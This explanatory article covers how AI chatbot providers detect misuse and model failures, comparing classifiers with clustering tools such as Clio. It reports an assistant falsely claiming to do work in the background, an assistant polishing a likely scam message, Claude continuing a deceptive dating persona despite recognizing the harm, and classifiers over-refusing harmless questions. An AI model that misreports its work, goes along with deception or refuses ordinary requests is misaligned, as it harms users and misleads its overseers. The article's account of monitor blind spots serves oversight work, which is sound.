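# Clustering and classifiers for finding unexpected behavior in AI chatbot traffic

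## Looking for behavior that nobody listed in advance

Companies that run AI chatbots log users' conversations and search the logs for misuse and malfunction, mainly with classifiers and clustering. A classifier is a model that scores each conversation against a category defined in advance, such as spam or threats of violence. Clustering groups conversations by similarity, without predefined categories, and an analyst then reviews the groups. The choice between them matters most for unknown unknowns, which are uses or failures that nobody had thought to look for.

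Suppose a thousand accounts each ask a chatbot in the same week for a short letter to a town council, written in the voice of a worried local resident who opposes a new bypass. People often ask for help with letters like this, so a reviewer who read any one of the requests would find nothing wrong with it. Together, the requests make up a fake grassroots campaign. The evidence is how similar they are and how many accounts sent them, which a reviewer can't see from a single conversation.

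Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, describes a similar case on its Alignment Science Blog. A request to click a button on a website could come from someone testing the site or from a click farm that defrauds advertising systems. Standard monitoring typically uses classifiers trained on interactions that are individually harmful, and a single click request gives them little evidence to tell the two apart.

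### Why nobody reads all the traffic

Traffic means the conversations that real users have with a deployed AI system. Traffic logs contain the users' messages and the model's replies, which the provider can usually link to accounts. Logs of agents (systems that carry out multi-step work with software tools) also record tool use. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026), a technical report on a log-analysis tool from the company Rival, breaks each agent run into a sequence of messages, tool calls and observations (what the tools returned).

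A lot of chatbot traffic has little content. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations whose users agreed to their release in exchange for free access to OpenAI's models. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, drew a sample of roughly 100,000 of these conversations for OpenAI. About 67% of the sample had two user turns or fewer, and 3% consisted of one message containing only a greeting.

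The most obvious reason nobody reads all the traffic is its volume. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) put it at millions of messages a day in *Clio*, the paper on Anthropic's log-analysis tool of the same name. Someone who reads one conversation a minute for eight hours a day gets through 480, so a million conversations would take about eight working years. If the thousand bypass letters were scattered among that million, the reader would find one roughly every two days and would have to remember it through about a thousand unrelated conversations before reaching the next.

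Privacy is a reason not to have people read the conversations, since users put sensitive personal and business information into them. Tamkin and colleagues also cite the welfare of the reviewers, because the work is repetitive and some of the material is distressing.

### What tests before release can miss

Companies test their models before release with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks, and hire red-teamers, who try to provoke bad behavior. Tamkin and colleagues point out that such methods "can only test for issues we think to look for". Sheahan and Carroll add that test prompts can be narrow or unrepresentative, and that a model may recognize them as tests.

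Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, ask how a developer can know when to stop testing, given that some failures will always remain unseen. They start from an old statistical problem. A naturalist has catalogued the animals seen so far and wants the probability that the next one belongs to a new species. The classic Good-Turing estimate, in its simplest form, is

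(number of species seen exactly once) / (number of animals seen).

If four kinds of failure each occur exactly once in 500 test runs, the chance that the next run shows a new kind is around 4/500, or 0.8%. Li and colleagues replace this estimate with an upper bound that stays valid, with a chosen probability, however often the developer checks it. The developer can then stop testing when the bound drops below a set tolerance.

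The method needs one rule for deciding whether an output is a failure and another for deciding whether that failure is new. Developers can write the second rule as they go, for instance by counting a failure as new if their existing fixes would not address it. But someone still has to recognize the failure, one output at a time. Judged individually, each bypass letter would count as a success, and a thousand extra successes would lower the bound, so the campaign would make the system look slightly safer.

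### The basic measures

Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), a blog post that accompanied the paper, distinguishes "top-down" from "bottom-up" methods. Top-down methods, such as classifiers, start from a list of things to look for, while bottom-up methods start from the conversations.

To see how people measure a classifier, suppose the company has found the bypass campaign and trained a classifier to pick out its letters. In a week of one million conversations, the classifier marks 2,000. Of these, 800 belong to the campaign and 1,200 come from residents who really do dislike the bypass.

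| Term | Meaning | In the bypass example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base rate | How common a behavior is in all traffic | 1,000 of 1,000,000, or 0.1% |
| Flag rate | The share of conversations that the classifier marks | 2,000 of 1,000,000, or 0.2% |
| Precision | The share of flagged cases that are true cases | 800 of 2,000, or 40% |
| Recall | The share of true cases that the method catches | 800 of 1,000, or 80% |

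The flag rate here is twice the base rate, so it overstates how common the campaign was. Precision also depends on the base rate. If the campaign had sent ten letters instead of a thousand, and the error rates were the same, the classifier would catch eight letters and still flag about 1,200 honest residents. Precision would fall from 40% to about 0.7%.

Recall is the fraction of true cases that a method finds. Calculating it requires the total number of true cases, including those the method missed, so someone needs a separate way to find them. That total is known in a made-up example, but not for a behavior that nobody has listed.

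A clustering algorithm groups texts whose embeddings are close together. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. When Anthropic clustered a million Claude conversations, the groups included dream interpretation, crossword hints and requests to count the r's in "strawberry". Nobody had to list these topics in advance. But a cluster's precision and recall can't be measured until someone decides what the cluster should contain.

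### Unexpected users and unexpected models

Writers use "unknown unknowns" for both user behavior and model behavior that the designers did not expect, but the two are worth distinguishing. The bypass campaign is an example of unexpected user behavior. Models sometimes behave unexpectedly even in response to ordinary requests.

*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) gives examples of unexpected behavior from OpenAI's ChatGPT. In one conversation, the assistant repeatedly promised to do work in the background and gave delivery times. It had no ability to do this, and admitted so after the user had waited for hours. In another, the assistant ended eight consecutive turns by asking the same question about whether to go ahead, when it could have gone ahead without asking.

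A user's intent tends to show in the request, while a failure by the model shows in the reply or in the user's annoyance afterwards. A tool that groups conversations by the task requested could therefore easily put the fabricated progress reports together with successful work of the same kind. A provider can close an abusive account, but to stop a recurring failure it has to change the model or the product around it.

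Some cases belong to both categories. One user in Sheahan's collection asked for help rewriting a message that asked someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The assistant had earlier cautioned against asking for money but polished the message anyway. OpenAI holds that if the user meant to mislead someone, this was human misuse and a matter for its usage policies. That seems right about the user, but the assistant's change of stance would interest an engineer whatever the user intended.

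Secondhand accounts can also blur what went wrong. Tamkin and colleagues report that Anthropic's safety classifiers wrongly flagged conversations about combat statistics in the game Dungeons & Dragons. Platformer's *How Claude uses AI to identify new threats*, a journalist's account with interviews, instead describes Claude refusing to answer the players. These are separate faults, in the monitoring and the chatbot respectively, so fixing one may not fix the other.

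### Noticing, measuring and catching

"Finding" a behavior in traffic can mean noticing that it exists, measuring how common it is, or catching each instance. A method can be good at one of these and poor at the others.

Noticing a behavior is the least demanding task. An analyst who saw a group of forty bypass letters would have enough to start investigating, even if 960 others had ended up elsewhere and a few honest letters had got in. But failing to notice a behavior is little evidence that it is absent. Tamkin and colleagues state that Clio cannot conclusively prove the absence of a behavior.

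Measuring needs a representative sample and labels that someone can trust. Sheahan and Carroll work through what a sample of 100,000 conversations can show about rare failures. One observed event corresponds to a rate of 0.001%. If the true rate is 0.003%, the probability of seeing no event at all is

(1 − 0.00003)^100,000 ≈ e^−3 ≈ 5%,

so the sample has a 95% chance of containing at least one. If the true rate is 0.001%, the same arithmetic gives a 37% chance of seeing nothing. These figures also assume that whoever or whatever labels the sample recognizes the event when it comes up.

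A sample is close to useless for catching individual cases, because one percent of the week's traffic would contain only about ten of the thousand letters. The method has to use little enough compute to run on all the traffic, which in practice favors classifiers and simple text searches.

Several systems therefore use an open-ended method to find a pattern and a fixed check to detect it afterwards. *TnT-LLM* (Wan, Safavi and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-phase version from Microsoft. A language model drafts categories from a small sample of texts, then labels a larger sample to train a lightweight classifier that can cover the whole collection. Dar describes a similar approach for agents, where once a team understands a bug, such as an agent skipping a required tool, it writes a check that fails if the bug returns.

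Categories can also come from a mix of sources. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), a study of Microsoft's M365 Copilot Chat, merged categories that TnT-LLM had generated from WildChat with others from product managers, then used a language model to sort Copilot prompts into the merged set. Some of the categories were bottom-up, but the list was fixed before it was applied to Copilot's traffic. A use that neither WildChat users nor product managers had come up with would presumably have no category of its own.

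### Where the open-ended approach came from

Tamkin and colleagues trace this approach to research on exploratory search, which deals with people who cannot yet say exactly what they are looking for. In 1989, Marcia Bates described "berrypicking", in which people's questions change as they search. Ben Shneiderman's rule for designers of visual tools was "Overview first, zoom and filter, then details on demand". By 2014, investigative journalists had a tool called Overview that clustered large collections of documents for them to browse.

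The methods come from text mining, the extraction of useful information from large bodies of text. Topic models such as Latent Dirichlet Allocation identify words that tend to occur together, and later tools cluster embeddings. These methods handle large volumes of text well, but a person has to interpret the resulting groups. Wan and colleagues cite an older comparison of that task to reading tea leaves.

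Language models made the groups easier to understand. In *Using Large Language Models to Generate, Validate, and Apply User Intent Taxonomies* (2023), Shah, White and colleagues used language models at Microsoft to analyze logs of search and newer, chat-like services and work out what people wanted. TnT-LLM followed in March 2024 and was tested on Bing Copilot conversations. It has a language model briefly summarize each conversation, draft a list of categories from one batch of summaries, and revise the list with each further batch.

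A month later, *Concept Induction* (Lam, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) presented LLooM, a tool from Stanford and the University of Washington. LLooM uses a language model to propose concepts from samples of text and then score every text against them. For a set of misogynistic social media posts, the embedding-based tool BERTopic produced topics like "women, power, female", while LLooM produced "Criticism of traditional gender roles", with a written question for deciding whether a post fits. Across four datasets, LLooM's concepts covered 93% of the texts on average, compared with 77.7% for the cluster-based topics.

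Anthropic published Clio in December 2024, after about six months of development, according to Platformer. Clio summarizes conversations, groups the summaries and labels the groups, and Anthropic has used it to find real coordinated spam. Tamkin and colleagues, who developed Clio, say its core techniques were not new. They added scale, at a cost of $48.81 per 100,000 conversations, and access to the live traffic of a major chatbot. In 2026, Sheahan used language models to diagnose and cluster their own failures, and Dar clustered the individual steps of an agent's run.

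Most of the published evidence on these tools comes from the companies that built them. Anthropic reports on Clio, Microsoft on TnT-LLM, OpenAI on its own work to find failures, and Rival on Taxi. University research is more independent, but its data is less like chatbot traffic. Lam and colleagues analyzed material such as social media posts and research abstracts, and Li and colleagues used synthetic data and records of coding agents. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that companies have commercial reasons to publish little, and they leave business customers out of their own published results.

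Sheahan and Carroll tried a partial workaround for this. They took the openings of WildChat conversations, had newer OpenAI models write the next reply, and compared the failure rates with those in ChatGPT's real traffic. For three recent models, the predictions were off by a factor of about three on average, and they were much worse for failures tied to agent work. An outside researcher could repeat the WildChat half of the study, but checking the predictions against real traffic required OpenAI's private logs.

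## How classifiers for known harms work and what they leave out

Automated checks for misuse usually begin with a written list of prohibited uses. The provider describes each harm, turns the description into labeled examples or instructions for a language model, and has the resulting classifier score every conversation. The provider then sets a threshold score for flagging conversations and decides whether a flag should block the reply, warn the user or send the conversation to a human reviewer.

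### From a written policy to an action

Anthropic's list of known harms is its Usage Policy, which covers areas such as child safety, election integrity and cybersecurity (*Building safeguards for Claude*, 2025). Outside specialists in subjects like terrorism and mental health try difficult prompts on the models to find weak points in the policy, and Anthropic uses the results to revise its rules and detection systems.

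The classifiers are themselves Claude models. Anthropic either prompts them with instructions or fine-tunes them, which means training them further for one task. Several can run at once during a conversation, each covering one type of harm. A prompted classifier is quick to change because only its instructions need rewriting. A fine-tuned one can be smaller and cheaper to run, but it needs labeled examples.

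There are few real examples of a rare harm to train a classifier on, so a provider may have to generate synthetic ones. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes classifiers trained on synthetic data. Anthropic wrote rules in plain language for what Claude should and shouldn't help with, then generated training examples from those rules. For instance, Claude should help with college chemistry homework, but not with making the chemicals on the strictest list of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

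The best threshold depends on which mistake does more harm. A low threshold catches more true cases but also flags more innocent users. Anthropic was strict about biology with Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026. It expected many false positives among legitimate biologists and accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic. Anthropic said Fable 5's safeguards would trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average across all topics. A journalist for Understanding AI asked the model "What is protein?" the day after the announcement, and the question triggered a switch to a weaker model, according to *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

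A flag can have mild or severe consequences. If a user seems to be trying to produce spam or malware, Anthropic can steer the reply by adding to Claude's system prompt (the background instructions the model receives with the conversation). In a few kinds of cases, it stops the reply altogether. With Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, Anthropic passes some flagged requests to an older model and blocks others, depending on which classifier flagged them. These classifiers also check files and web search results, so text in a document can trigger a flag even if the user never typed it. For repeated violations, Anthropic may warn the user or close the account.

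OpenAI (2025) describes a broadly similar system, which combines real-time classifiers for text, images and audio with human review. Both companies also check for known child abuse material. Anthropic compares digital fingerprints of uploaded images with a database, and OpenAI relies partly on blocklists from the Internet Watch Foundation. Fingerprint matching is about as narrow as a predefined category can get, since it finds copies of images that someone has already catalogued.

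OpenAI is more specific about what happens to individual users of other companies' products. *Safety checks*, its guide for developers who build on its models, says that after a "high confidence" violation OpenAI blocks the identifier the developer assigned to that user, and that it cannot currently unblock individual identifiers. A false flag could therefore lock out an innocent person permanently, which is a good reason for a high threshold. If violations continue, the developer's whole organization can also lose access. OpenAI says the current restrictions are for suspicious activity in biology and chemistry and warns that the criteria may change.

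### A nuclear classifier in tests and in use

Anthropic built one of its classifiers with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for the nuclear stockpile, to separate questions about developing nuclear weapons from talk of nuclear energy, medicine or policy. After a year of red-teaming Claude, the agency gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators, which Anthropic turned into a classifier and tested on synthetic prompts. NNSA checked the scores against the expected labels, and Anthropic used the agency's comments to refine the classifier. Testing on synthetic prompts protected both NNSA's classified information and Anthropic's user data.

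In the preliminary test the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the benign ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. These figures also give away the makeup of the test. Every error was a missed harmful prompt, so the harmful share of the test set must have been about

(1 − 0.962) / (1 − 0.948) ≈ 73%.

FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at more than 300 prompts, which would leave about 80 benign ones. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.7% of benign prompts would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of those 80, since (1 − 0.037)^80 ≈ 0.05. Zero false positives in this test is therefore compatible with a true false-positive rate of a few percent, which would mean a very large number of wrongly flagged conversations in a chatbot's traffic.

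The classifier produced false flags when Anthropic ran it on a portion of real traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged people who were only discussing the news. A language model then reviewed several flagged conversations together and correctly identified the news discussions as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. This is encouraging, but they were using deliberately alarming prompts, and a cautious user with bad intentions would be harder to catch.

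### Why rare harms produce mostly false flags

The test set was nearly three-quarters harmful, while real traffic is almost entirely harmless. The effect of this on precision follows from a short formula, in which the false positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that the classifier flags:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)).

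In a hypothetical example, a classifier with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate screens 10 million conversations, 100 of which are harmful.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | about 10,000 | about 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |

Of the roughly 10,090 flagged conversations, 90 are true cases, so precision is 0.9%. At the earlier pace of 480 conversations a day, a reviewer would need 21 working days to read them all and would find about four true cases a day. For half of the flags to be true, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 110,000.

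A second, more careful check can raise precision a lot. If it keeps 90% of the true flags and only 1% of the false ones, 81 true flags and 100 false ones remain. Precision rises to about 45%, but the second check also discards nine true flags, which become missed cases.

Anthropic's newer classifiers have this two-stage design. The first stage screens all traffic with a probe, a classifier that uses very little compute and reads the model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes while producing a reply). A more powerful classifier then makes the final decision on suspicious exchanges. The first stage can tolerate more false positives because its flags lead to another check rather than a refusal. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the paper describing them, reports that the system wrongly refused 0.05% of harmless queries in production. The first generation had raised refusals of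 harmless queries by 0.38%. Even at 0.05%, the system would wrongly refuse 5,000 of every 10 million harmless queries.

False flags also fall unevenly across users. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on the first generation, reports a false positive rate of 1.5% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, and 26% on PhD-level chemistry questions from GPQA. Larger classifiers generally did better on both sets, so part of the problem seems to be that small models can't interpret expert chemistry well enough to classify it. Working chemists could therefore be wrongly flagged far more often than a low average rate across all traffic would suggest.

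### What classifiers do best

Classifiers still suit harms that a provider can describe. Their clearest advantage is that they need only one conversation to detect a harm. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the company's biological classifier blocked a request in May 2026 for help with a grant application for risky virus research. The block led to an investigation that uncovered a platform serving dozens of life-science researchers in regions where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. A method that needs a group of similar conversations could easily have missed the first request.

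Classifiers can also act before harm is done, by stopping a reply while the model is writing it. Clustering needs a collection of finished conversations, so it can only inform what the provider does next. To stop a reply in time, a classifier has to be fast, which limits its size. Anthropic's safeguards plan for more dangerous models pairs real-time classifiers with more powerful ones that run afterwards.

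The third use is measurement over months. Because the definition stays fixed, a provider can compare March with September, and if it knows the classifier's error rates it can correct for them:

base rate = (flag rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate).

This works well for common behavior. If 2% of the 10 million conversations belonged to the category, the classifier above would produce about 180,000 true flags and 9,800 false ones, and a doubling of the behavior would be obvious. If only 100 conversations were harmful, a doubling would raise the total from 10,090 flags to 10,180. That total would vary by about 100 from one period to the next by chance, so reviewers couldn't reliably detect the increase without sorting the true flags from the false.

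Comparing flag rates over time also requires the definition to stay fixed in practice, but providers keep adjusting their classifiers. Fable 5 answered "What is protein?" normally within days of the question triggering a downgrade. A fall in the flag rate that week could have come from the adjustment rather than from a change in what users asked. Running an unchanged copy of the old classifier on a sample of new traffic would distinguish the two causes.

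### Behavior outside the categories

If nobody has written a category for a behavior, the existing classifiers will usually give it a low score. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues name this as one of two weaknesses that led Anthropic to add another kind of monitoring for agents that operate a computer.

The obvious remedy is a catch-all category for other harms. Sumers and colleagues tried something close to this when they had a language model summarize users' activity. They gave the model a list of harms to look for and told it to report anything else overtly harmful. The model flagged attempts to buy explosive precursors, which the list did not explicitly cover.

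The catch-all instruction improves on a fixed list, but it covers only conversations that the model classifies as harmful. It can catch requests about explosive precursors, which one list omitted, because they are obviously dangerous. It would miss the bypass letters from the earlier example, because each is a polite request for help with local politics. Lowering the threshold for flagging would bring in more odd but innocent conversations, and the innocent ones would soon overwhelm the reviewers because harmful conversations are rare.

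Another remedy is to make new categories easier to add. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* describes a model that takes a written policy and judges content against it. OpenAI first built the approach for internal use, and it suits harms that are new, changing, or too rare to supply training examples. An analyst could plausibly write a definition and have results the same day. However, the model is slower than a small dedicated classifier, so applying it to all traffic would be expensive. The analyst also can't write the definition until somebody has noticed the behavior.

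A new definition can also be applied only to conversations that are still stored. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that users of Fable 5 must accept Anthropic keeping prompts and outputs for 30 days. If Anthropic kept no other records, a definition written today could not show whether the behavior began last month or last year.

A set of categories can cover every observation and still miss important differences between them. In a study of malicious activity on Claude, Anthropic fitted all 13,873 of its observations into an existing framework of attack methods. But the framework had no category for the behaviors that set the most dangerous actors apart and determined how fast and how widely they worked. As a result, it couldn't separate the people an investigator would most want to find from the rest.

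A classifier can also miss cases that matter because its category excludes them. In two of the five biological cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report, the company found that its biological classifier had largely not impeded the work, which it says was by design. A test of the classifier's recall would not have revealed this, because recall measures only how many cases within the category are caught. Anthropic concludes that classifiers cannot be the only safeguard in fields where the same knowledge can be used for medicine and weapons, and it favors restricting the most advanced biological capabilities to trusted users.

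### What a single score discards

A classifier often outputs a single number. Two conversations might both score 0.8 on a nuclear classifier, one because a student is arguing about a news story and the other because someone wants help with a weapon. The score doesn't show this difference, so a reviewer has to read both conversations.

The provider loses more information when it adds up the scores. Sumers and colleagues describe the usual practice of turning flags into a violation rate for each user. An account with 20 flags in 1,000 conversations has a rate of 2%, whether it belongs to a crime novelist or to a fraudster who hides fraudulent requests among ordinary ones. The provider also loses patterns among the flags. Anthropic learned through clustering that a batch of false flags came from Dungeons & Dragons players, which nobody could have worked out from the scores alone.

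Running separate classifiers for separate harms recovers some of this, since the provider knows which one fired. Models like gpt-oss-safeguard go further and return their reasoning with each decision. A reviewer could then sort the flags by reason and deal with all the news stories together. But when a conversation violates nothing, the explanation only has to cover why the policy doesn't apply, so it can leave out that the user asked for something strange or that the chatbot promised work it could not do. The reasoning also takes longer to produce, so it is more practical for flagged conversations than for all traffic.

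### Harm spread over many conversations

Sometimes a classifier has a category for a harm, but the evidence lies outside the conversation. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes an app studio that ran more than 20 dating apps advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas on these apps talking with at least 25,000 people. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages for the personas. Fraud is a foreseeable use of a chatbot, but the studio's instructions to Claude read like those for an ordinary role-play or companion service, and no conversation showed the deception or the money involved.

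The narrowest fix is to give the classifier more of the conversation. Anthropic's first-generation system classified inputs and outputs separately, while its successor classifies each reply together with what prompted it. In Anthropic's tests with human attackers, this change cut successful attacks by more than half. The change would do little against the dating apps, where both the prompts and the replies looked like harmless role-play.

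Counting flags by account can also reveal patterns across conversations, but only if individual conversations score at least slightly higher than normal. If each bypass letter gets the same score as any other letter to a council, the total for a thousand of them shows only that there were a thousand letters. The same applies to clicks from a click farm. To detect this kind of abuse, Anthropic also looks for signs such as unusual spikes in account activity and compares its records with outside reports.

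The dating case suggests that a conversation's text can contain signs of harm that its classifiers miss. In a small number of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, Claude's reasoning, which it writes before the reply, showed that it had recognized the harm, but it continued in the persona anyway. Some of these exchanges involved users who disclosed serious illness or acute distress. A monitor that read the reasoning might have found a lead there, though it would have found none in most exchanges.

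### Misses that nobody reviews

Reviewers normally see only what the classifier has flagged, so they find and correct its false positives but not the cases it missed. Sumers and colleagues note that privacy and the volume of traffic make it hard to review what wasn't flagged.

A random check of unflagged conversations would do little to show how many harmful ones the classifier missed. In the illustration above, ten harmful conversations remain among almost ten million unflagged ones, or about one in a million. If reviewers read 10,000 unflagged conversations at random, they would have roughly a 1% chance of finding even one of the ten. Providers therefore have to estimate recall from synthetic prompts or red-teaming, which cover harms that somebody has already thought to write down.

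Reviewers are more likely to find harmful conversations that a classifier missed if they sample those that scored just below its threshold. The sample also shows whether the threshold is too high. But a behavior that none of the classifier's categories cover may score close to zero, like ordinary requests for crossword hints or cover letters, and the sample would then leave it out.

Providers can also choose what to review by account instead of by classifier score. Anthropic recently reviewed 30 days of activity that it had linked to adversarial state institutions. It found roughly 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science and some with notable potential for harm. This method works even when no classifier has flagged the content, but the provider has to know which accounts to suspect, and the review exposes a good deal of legitimate work to investigators.

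Other leads come from outside the logs. Anthropic says it learns of suspicious activity from its enforcement team, intelligence partners and open sources as well as from its detection tools, and it uses the findings to improve its classifiers. A tip from outside can reveal harm that the classifiers missed. But it reaches Anthropic only if someone noticed the harm and connected it to the chatbot, which is more likely when a business is hacked than when a user quietly comes to rely on Claude for companionship.

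## How conversations are summarized, grouped and labeled

Clio summarizes, groups and labels conversations in several stages, and each stage affects what an analyst can find. Anthropic calls the tool Anthropic Insights in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), but other researchers still call it Clio.

### From a conversation to a summary

An analyst first chooses which conversations to study, usually a random sample of Claude traffic. The analyst can narrow the sample with a text search or a yes-or-no question that a model answers for each conversation. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic had Claude 3 Haiku, a small and cheap model, pick out conversations that related even loosely to US politics or voting, and ran Clio on those. Any relevant conversation that Haiku missed was left out of the analysis.

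The sampling method also affects the results. An analyst who draws conversations at random gives each the same chance of selection, but one who draws Claude's replies at random and keeps one per conversation is roughly 50 times as likely to include a conversation with 50 replies as a conversation with one. Tamkin and colleagues sampled conversations for their figures on general use and replies for their comparison of languages, so the percentages in the two analyses aren't directly comparable.

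Clio then extracts facets, which are attributes of a conversation such as its language, its length or the task the user requested. A simple program can count the turns, but a model has to extract most other facets. For the request facet, Haiku answers "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?" in at most two sentences of English. Its instructions are to leave out names and other proper nouns and to assume neither good nor bad faith.

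Tamkin and colleagues show Clio's output for several WildChat conversations. In one, a user wanted a caption for a reel, a short social media video.

| Stage | What is left of the conversation |
| --- | --- |
| Conversation | A request for a caption for a reel on why local small businesses should use video marketing |
| Summary | A request for a caption for a reel on the benefits of digital marketing for small businesses |
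| Base cluster | "Create engaging social media captions for diverse topics" |
| Middle cluster | "Create and optimize diverse social media content across platforms" |
| Top cluster | "Develop digital marketing strategies and content for diverse business needs" |

The summary changes the user's "video" marketing to "digital" marketing, the base cluster drops the small businesses, and the middle cluster drops the caption. These changes matter little for a caption request. The assistant's reply is also missing, because the question was about the user's request. The conversation could have ended up in the same clusters if the assistant had written a terrible caption or refused to write one.

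Haiku doesn't always follow its instructions. For example, its summary of another WildChat conversation mentions Jailbreak, the name of a Roblox game.

### From summaries to groups

Clio uses a publicly available model, all-mpnet-base-v2, to convert each summary into an embedding of 768 numbers. It clusters the answers to one facet at a time and uses the other facets later to sort and compare the clusters.

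The grouping algorithm is k-means, where k is the number of clusters. It tries to make the following total as small as possible:

J = Σ (j = 1 to k) Σ (x in C_j) ‖x − μ_j‖²

Here C_j is the set of embeddings in cluster j, μ_j is their average, and ‖x − μ_j‖² is the squared distance between an embedding x and that average. K-means looks for k clusters whose embeddings lie close to their cluster's average.

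The standard procedure starts with k centers. It assigns every embedding to the nearest center, moves each center to the average of the embeddings assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. The total J never increases, so the procedure eventually stops, but not necessarily at the best possible grouping. Different starting centers can produce different clusters from the same conversations.

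The formula can't determine k, so someone has to choose it. Adding clusters can always lower J until every conversation has its own cluster, which is useless. For example, suppose four summaries lie on a line at positions 1, 2, 9 and 10. With one cluster, the center is 5.5 and J is 65. With two clusters, the centers are 1.5 and 9.5 and J is 1. With four clusters, every summary is its own center and J is 0.

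Tamkin and colleagues adjust the number of clusters, k, to the size of the dataset and say it can reach many thousands. They don't publish the exact values, because abusers could use them to work out how much coordinated traffic they could send without it forming a separate cluster. As a rough guide, their cost estimate assumes an average of 100 conversations per cluster, or 1,000 clusters for 100,000 conversations.

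The method uses thousands of clusters because conversation types form "a continuous manifold" (the paper's term), shading into one another without clear gaps. A caption for a bakery's video is similar to an advertisement for the bakery, which is similar to a marketing plan, which is similar to a business plan. Any border between these types is partly arbitrary. With only ten clusters, one might cover all four types and need a title as vague as "Help with business". With thousands, each covers a narrow range of conversations and can have a title specific enough for an analyst to act on.

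Tamkin and colleagues warn that multiple clusters may describe the same behavior, so the size of a single cluster is a poor measure of how common a behavior is. Narrow clusters make this more likely. For example, k-means could group some of the thousand bypass letters with other letters to officials and the rest with discussions of road planning. K-means also assigns every summary to a cluster, however badly it fits, which is one way rare behavior can be missed.

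### From groups to a map

To name a cluster, Clio gives a larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 50 random summaries from the cluster and the 50 summaries outside it that are closest to its center. Sonnet then writes a two-sentence description and a title of at most ten words. The outside summaries help it choose a title that distinguishes the cluster from similar ones, such as social media captions from blog posts.

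The 50 summaries Sonnet receives from a large cluster may not include a minority pattern. If 2% of the conversations in the cluster share some odd feature, the chance that none of them appears among the 50 summaries is about 0.98^50, or 36%. Even if one appears, Sonnet's instructions are to write a title that reflects most of the summaries. Clio then removes clusters that fall below its aggregation threshold or whose titles reveal private information, except in safety investigations.

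A list of several thousand titles is still too long to browse, so Claude arranges the clusters in a hierarchy. It works on groups of about 40 similar clusters, proposes broader categories for each group, and merges duplicates. It then assigns each cluster to the best available parent and renames the parents to match what they received. The process repeats until few enough categories remain at the top. To get from 1,000 base clusters to 10 top clusters in three levels, for instance, each level has to be

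(10 / 1,000)^(1/2) = 1/10

the size of the level below it.

Claude must give every cluster a parent, even when nothing fits well. In the WildChat examples, a question about reducing the load on a graphics processor and a question about which concepts are "epistemologically real but not metaphysically real" ended up under "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields". An analyst who read only the top level would learn almost nothing about either question.

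The last stage is a map that places similar clusters near each other. To draw it, a technique called UMAP reduces the 768 dimensions to two, without changing the clusters. The analyst can zoom in, check whether a cluster has grown over time, or color the clusters by another facet. For example, coloring the map by the share of refused requests shows where refusals are common. For public data, or in authorized safety work, the analyst can also open conversations from a cluster to check that its title is accurate.

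### How the question shapes the groups

Clustering requires no list of categories, but someone has to write the facet question, and that question determines which conversations count as similar. The six invented conversations below include three false promises like the ones Sheahan found in ChatGPT's traffic.

| Conversation | Task requested | How the assistant behaved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Fix a Python script | Fixed it |
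| B | Fix a Python script | Promised to finish it in the background |
| C | Write a cover letter | Wrote it |
| D | Write a cover letter | Promised to finish it in the background |
| E | Plan a trip to Lisbon | Planned it |
| F | Plan a trip to Lisbon | Promised to finish it in the background |

Grouping the conversations by task gives three pairs (A and B, C and D, E and F). Their titles would be about code, cover letters and travel, and wouldn't mention the one failure in each pair. Grouping them by the assistant's behavior gives two groups of three. A, C and E are ordinary successes, while B, D and F could get a title like "Promise to finish work in the background", which an engineer would notice immediately.

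Real summaries would separate less neatly. A model describing the assistant's behavior would probably also mention the task ("promised to finish the cover letter later"), and the embedding would reflect both. With thousands of clusters, the false promises might still split up by task, but the cluster titles could now mention the promises.

The main advantage of the open-ended method is that it can reveal false promises by the assistant even if nobody thought to look for them. A classifier for false promises can't be built until someone thinks of them, but a facet about the assistant's behavior only requires someone to think that its behavior might be interesting. Someone still has to include that facet, because coloring a map of tasks can't reveal false promises if no facet picks them up.

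The wording of the question also affects the answers. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a facet about the user's attitude toward running. Claude would assign an attitude to every conversation, and might infer from a request for book recommendations that the user dislikes running, because reading is a stationary activity. Similarly, if a question asks what went wrong, Claude will report a problem even in conversations where nothing went wrong. The clusters then make problems look more common and more serious than they are. Anthropic recommends allowing the answer "nothing notable", or using a separate classifier to select the relevant conversations first.

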